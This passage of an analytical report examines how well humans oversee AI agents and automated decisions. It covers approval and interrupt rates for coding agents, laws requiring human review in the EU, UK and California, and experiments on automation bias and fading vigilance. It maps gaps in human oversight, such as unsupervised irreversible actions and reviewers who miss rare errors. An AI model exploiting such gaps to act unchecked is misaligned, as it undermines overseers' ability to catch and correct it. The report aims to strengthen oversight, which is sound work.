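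Agents have improved since November 2025, so developers may now adopt their suggestions more often. Some people may also have used AI to write comments posted from their own accounts, which makes the comparison less reliable. More importantly, adoption rates don't measure how many defects either kind of reviewer missed. A company could find out by randomly assigning similar changes to a human reviewer, an agent or both, then counting the defects found over the following year. Until then, the evidence for adding AI reviewers is much stronger than the evidence for removing human ones.

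### Approving and interrupting single actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how often people check an agent's actions one at a time.

New Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, a figure that *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also reports. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message) compared with 5% for new users.

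Some of the rise in interruptions would be expected even if users paid no more attention than before, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. They also step in far less often. If an agent takes ten actions per turn, a user who approves each action makes 1,000 decisions over 100 turns, while one who interrupts in 9% of turns steps in nine times. Those nine interventions may well be more useful than hundreds of routine approvals, but only if the user was watching at the right moments.

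The increase in automatic approval may not reflect growing trust in the agent. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic describes a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Anthropic changed that default in August 2026, so a new study would partly measure the company's choice instead of its users' choices.

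When agents do ask for permission, people approve 93% of the prompts, according to Resilient Cyber. The rate would also be high if everyone read the prompts and agents rarely proposed anything bad, so it isn't proof that nobody reads them, although it is often quoted as such. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed actions are harmful. An attentive user would refuse those 5 and approve 95. A user who refused 7 at random would approve 93 but stop, on average, only 0.35 of the 5 harmful ones. Telling these users apart requires a record of which actions each one refused.

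Willison thinks constant prompts wear people down. He believes that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't lead to safe behaviour, and he prefers that software screen the actions. He has long used such tools and his opinion is plausible, but it isn't a measurement.

Anthropic also looked at agents other than Claude Code, using the sample described earlier of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the calls. If that rate also held for the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible, about 0.2% of all calls, or roughly 2,200 in the sample, would be both irreversible and unsupervised. The number could be far lower if customers watch irreversible actions more closely, or as high as 8,000 if they don't watch them at all.

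Claude made these classifications without seeing customers' own systems, so it would miss a person who approves every payment in a separate program. Small errors could also change the lowest figures greatly. If Claude recognised 90% of irreversible actions but mislabelled 0.5% of reversible ones, the true share of irreversible actions would be about 0.3%. If it recognised only half of the irreversible actions and mislabelled no reversible ones, the share would be 1.6%.

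Having a human in the loop can also mean anything from reading each step to glancing at the final answer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about agents that handle medical records or move money. Anthropic is also studying its own product, and it benefits if customers appear to supervise it closely.

Anthropic concludes from its study that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. This conclusion rests partly on METR's estimate that a recent model has a time horizon of about five hours. The model would still fail half of the tasks of that length, so it would be reasonable for users to limit its freedom.

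### Did attention move, or did checking thin out?

One reassuring interpretation of these changes is that people have stopped spending time on routine work that software can check and now save their attention for the changes and actions that need it. Experienced users' interruptions fit this interpretation, as do the additional comments on AI-authored requests at He and colleagues' company. An experienced engineer who no longer approves every file edit but steps in when the agent starts on the wrong problem may be supervising better than before.

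A less comforting explanation is that people check less because they don't have time to check everything. They may also have become too willing to accept what the software produces, a tendency known as automation bias.

For pull requests, the second interpretation has more support. The company's pull requests for new features grew 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, while those for maintenance, such as updates and tidying, grew 1.9-fold. (A third of the requests had titles too vague to classify.) If reviewers had merely stopped reading routine changes, we would expect such changes to make up more of the total. The work became no more routine, yet the share of requests with a written human comment fell by almost half. Some people at AI companies describe a similar decline in checking in their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely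 looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models.

The evidence doesn't show whether human checking of single actions has become more or less effective. Anthropic reports how often users interrupt an agent, but effective checking depends on whether they interrupt when it is about to do something harmful. Nobody outside the company can check this, and the company itself would need to judge the actions users let through as well as those they stopped.

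A company can make the question easier to answer for its own code. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. If a company exempts updates to software components, for example, it can later count the defects in those updates and withdraw the exemption if there are too many. If reviewers instead approve changes they haven't read, those changes will be recorded as human-approved like any others, and the company won't know which code nobody has read.

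## Where does the law require a person, and do the people who check catch errors?

Laws in the EU, the UK and California require some human involvement when software refuses someone a loan or causes them to lose their job, but usually not when it decides a small refund or changes code. Some require a person in every case, some require one only when somebody asks for a review, and some require only a supervisor who could stop the system. Experiments suggest that people who check the software's decisions miss many errors, especially when the software is usually right.

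The amount of human work the law requires depends heavily on the type of duty. Suppose a lender's agents handle 1,000 loan applications a day and refuse 300. If a person must decide every case, the lender needs 1,000 human decisions a day. If a person must reconsider a refusal only when the applicant asks, and 5% of refused applicants do, it needs 15 a day. If a person must only be able to monitor and stop the agents, the law sets no number of human decisions, and one supervisor might be enough.

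### A person decides every case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies regardless of the technology used, whether an old credit scorecard or an AI agent.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled who makes the decision when one company calculates a credit score and another acts on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Bristows'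 *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

Adding an employee at the end of the process may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22. If an agent recommends refusing a loan and the employee nearly always agrees, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. The SCHUFA case concerned a score passed from one company to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when the same company runs the agent and employs the reviewer.

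California has a narrower but more detailed rule for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill the year before, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, for example with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it.

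The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. If someone shows in a legal dispute that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a public prosecutor who sues can also seek punitive damages. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". A manager who reads a productivity score, glances at a file and dismisses the worker could argue that the score was only one factor.

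AB 1979, a law signed the same day, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### A person reviews a case on request

Article 22 has three exceptions, so many automated decisions in the EU remain legal. A company may decide without human involvement if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the explicit consent of the person affected. It must then protect that person's rights, which may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. That right is mandatory under the contract and consent exceptions, and the number of checks then depends on how many people complain.

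The UK has made this its general approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

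The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, but EU governments seem to have resisted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft from the Council, where member states negotiate, that appeared to drop the change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament must agree its own position before the two can negotiate, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so none of this is law yet.

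### A person can monitor and stop the system

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use certain AI systems rather than each decision those systems make. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether someone can repay a loan and deciding whether to promote or dismiss an employee. The Act's human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely.

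Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that human oversight be possible. A lender could comply even if its supervisor went a whole day without overruling the system, although it might still violate Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 specifies how many people must check a result only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though national law may waive this for police and border control.

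Companies also have more time to comply than under the original law. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

### A refund, a loan, a dismissal and a code change

The table shows what these laws would typically require for four decisions that an agent might make.

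| Decision | EU data-protection law | UK data-protection law | California's SB 947, from July 2027 | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refusing a personal loan | A person decides, or reviews on request if an exception applies | A person reviews on request | Nothing | A person can monitor and stop the system |
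| Dismissal | A person decides in nearly all cases | A person reviews on request | A person takes part in every decision | A person can monitor and stop the system |
| Code change | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing |

The EU's exceptions rarely help an employer that automates dismissals. The employer would struggle to show that it can't end a contract without automation, and an employee who fears for their job can hardly consent freely.

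The refunds row is the least certain. Refusing a £15 refund for socks is probably not "similarly significant", but refusing a £3,000 refund for a cancelled holiday might be. The ICO reads the term broadly. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the ICO's draft guidance lists effects on finances and choices as signs of significance, and gives dynamic pricing as an example. A shop that lets agents decide large refunds should therefore offer a review on request.

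None of these laws normally requires anyone to read a pull request, although rules for particular products, such as medical devices, may. If a lender's agent changes the code that decides loans, one careless line could cause thousands of wrong refusals. Each refused applicant may have a right to human review, but data-protection law doesn't treat the code change as a decision about any of them. Checking the change properly could prevent more harm than reviewing hundreds of refusals.

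### When does a human check count?

A law that restricts "solely automated" decisions gives companies a reason to add a person, even one who changes nothing. The UK's new law tries to prevent this by treating a decision as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the ICO, published its interpretation on 31 March in a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the automated result and be able to overrule it, and rubber-stamping isn't enough.

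Courts have begun to apply a similar test. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic.

A manager's statement that a company checks its AI's output is weak evidence of careful checking, because companies may believe they check more than they do. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. But when the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment, it concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Keystone Law (2026). Both findings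 can be right, because the survey covered every use of AI, including uses that involve no decisions about people.

A formal sign-off can involve very little review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes PxDx, software used by the health insurer Cigna. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna accepted the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the software prepared a denial and a company doctor signed it, often in a batch with many others. According to internal records, doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

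At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a patient's file that quickly, let alone judge whether a test was medically necessary. At two minutes each, the denials would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to keep about 34 doctors busy for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, uses simple sorting instead of AI, and doesn't deny anyone treatment because the review takes place after patients have received care. Those patients could still receive a bill. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong. If the codes didn't match Cigna's policy, a careful doctor might have signed many of the same denials. But the sign-off could not have caught the cases in which the policy didn't suit the patient, and catching those is the main reason to involve a doctor.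 Patients were unlikely to catch many either, since Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Even reviewers with enough time tend to trust a system that is usually right. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this tendency, called automation bias. Students in a simulated flight task had to notice events on a set of gauges, and half of them also had a computer aid that announced the events. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always correct.

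When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid told them to do something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students with the aid did it about 65% of the time. They had everything they needed to catch the errors and knew that errors were possible.

Experts have the same problem, though experience helps. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

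| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a company that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from hiring experts. Experts did better only when the AI was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. People can reasonably disagree about ratings on a scale, and a yes-or-no question about a refund might be easier, but differences this large are hard to explain by disagreement alone.

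### Why attention fades

A supervisor who only has to monitor and stop a system can also miss signals during a long watch. Mackworth (1948) studied this problem for the Royal Air Force in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, when radar operators were missing signals. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. About 24 times an hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw this.

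They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last, so most of the decline happened within the first hour. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline.

Watching an agent edit code is more varied than watching a pointer, so attention may fade more slowly. But Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what they were looking for and had something to spot every two or three minutes. A supervisor of a reliable agent may wait for days and then have to recognise a type of mistake they have never seen. A company that relies on such supervision should at least rotate its supervisors, which means paying for more of them than it would need without rotation.

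### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening, and varied only how often a tool was present.

| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
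| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When nearly every image is harmless, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report something. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that volunteers corrected many of their misses when they could change their previous answer. Some of the errors came from pressing the usual key too quickly rather than from failing to see the target. An undo button would be a simple way to let reviewers correct such errors.

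The effect also occurs in real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over several months, so that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 scans in one set, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

This weakens the case for having people check everything. In the example firm, agents make 7,500 decisions a day and get 0.1% of them wrong, so a reviewer who checks 210 cases a day sees an error about once a week. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, they miss about 2.3 of the day's 7.5 errors even with every decision checked. A program that selects suspicious cases helps partly because it makes errors more common among the cases people see. In the earlier example, about one in 57 flagged cases was an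 error, compared with one in 1,000 overall, but that is still rare enough for reviewers to miss many of them.

### People who supervise AI decisions

More recent experiments had professionals oversee AI recommendations like those companies now use. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the largest, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

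The participants were equally likely to follow the discriminatory system and the fair one. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, although preventing it is one of the main reasons for requiring oversight. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

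Discrimination may be especially hard to catch because each decision can look reasonable by itself. If a system rejects slightly more women than equally qualified men, a reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice, but someone who compared a thousand decisions could find the pattern with a simple calculation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against checking individual cases for bias than against human oversight in general.

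Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested a more obvious type of error in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from a language model. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, they lowered them by about 23 points. The trial was small, and the doctors were not treating real patients.

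Effort also affects whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) with 2,784 people who evaluated an AI's suggestions, participants who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many workplaces unintentionally have the same rule. For example, an employee can approve a refund with one click, but to reject it they must work out the right answer and explain it to the customer.

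There is also evidence from outside the laboratory that people can resist bad advice. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score when they decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They considered the score alongside other information about each family. Reviewers who see only an agent's summary don't have other information to compare it with.

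### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world that restricted fully automated decisions, insisted on human discretion or required "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

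Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, so the promised protection doesn't exist. Green also argues that an agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial system can still point to the official who signs each decision, which makes it harder for critics to object to the system itself. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that official instead of the people who built or bought the system.

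The experiments support the first step quite well, at least for people who check one case after another with little information beyond the AI's answer. The second step is plausible but harder to prove, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have dropped the system without a human reviewer to point to. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter describes the same attitude in companies, complaining that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody looks over the output.

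Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions, but he would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. The AI Act is less strict. It requires the builders of high-risk systems to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but Skitka's students followed their aid even though they knew it could fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on the companies that provide the systems, because automation bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it.

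Green's criticism applies less to reviews done on request, because the people affected point out the errors, as they do in social media appeals. But many people never ask for a review, as Cigna expected.

### What could make checking work

Better training is the most common suggestion, and the evidence for it is mixed. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken 20 hours of AI training and still followed bad advice, though the training may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience an aid's failures during practice and only warned the others about them. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but this didn't reliably stop them from following a wrong one. Practice with failures therefore looks more useful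 than a lecture about automation bias.

Reviewers need more than 1.2 seconds, but beyond some point more time may not help much. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

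Reviewers need the authority to overrule the agent in practice as well as on paper. A reviewer whose manager counts approvals per hour, or asks for a written justification only when the reviewer disagrees with the agent, has a good reason to agree. A company could ask for a short reason for approvals too, or have someone else correct the rejected cases. It could also check how often each reviewer overrules the agent. A rate of zero over thousands of cases should prompt questions, but setting a target would encourage reviewers to reject correct decisions.

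Mixing test cases with known errors into reviewers' work is probably the most promising reply to Green, because it produces the evidence he asks for. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback.

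Suppose the example firm plants 10 wrong decisions a day among each reviewer's 210 real ones. Checking them takes 20 minutes, at two minutes each. Reviewers now meet an error in almost 5% of cases instead of 0.1%, which should keep them more alert. The firm must keep the planted decisions from taking effect. They must also look like mistakes that agents really make, or reviewers will learn to spot only the tests.

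After 20 working days, the firm has 200 test results for each reviewer. If a reviewer caught 160 of the test errors, their true catch rate for similar errors is probably between 74% and 86%. The firm can also adjust its count of real errors to include those the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 80% on average and find six real errors in a day, the agents probably made about 7.5.
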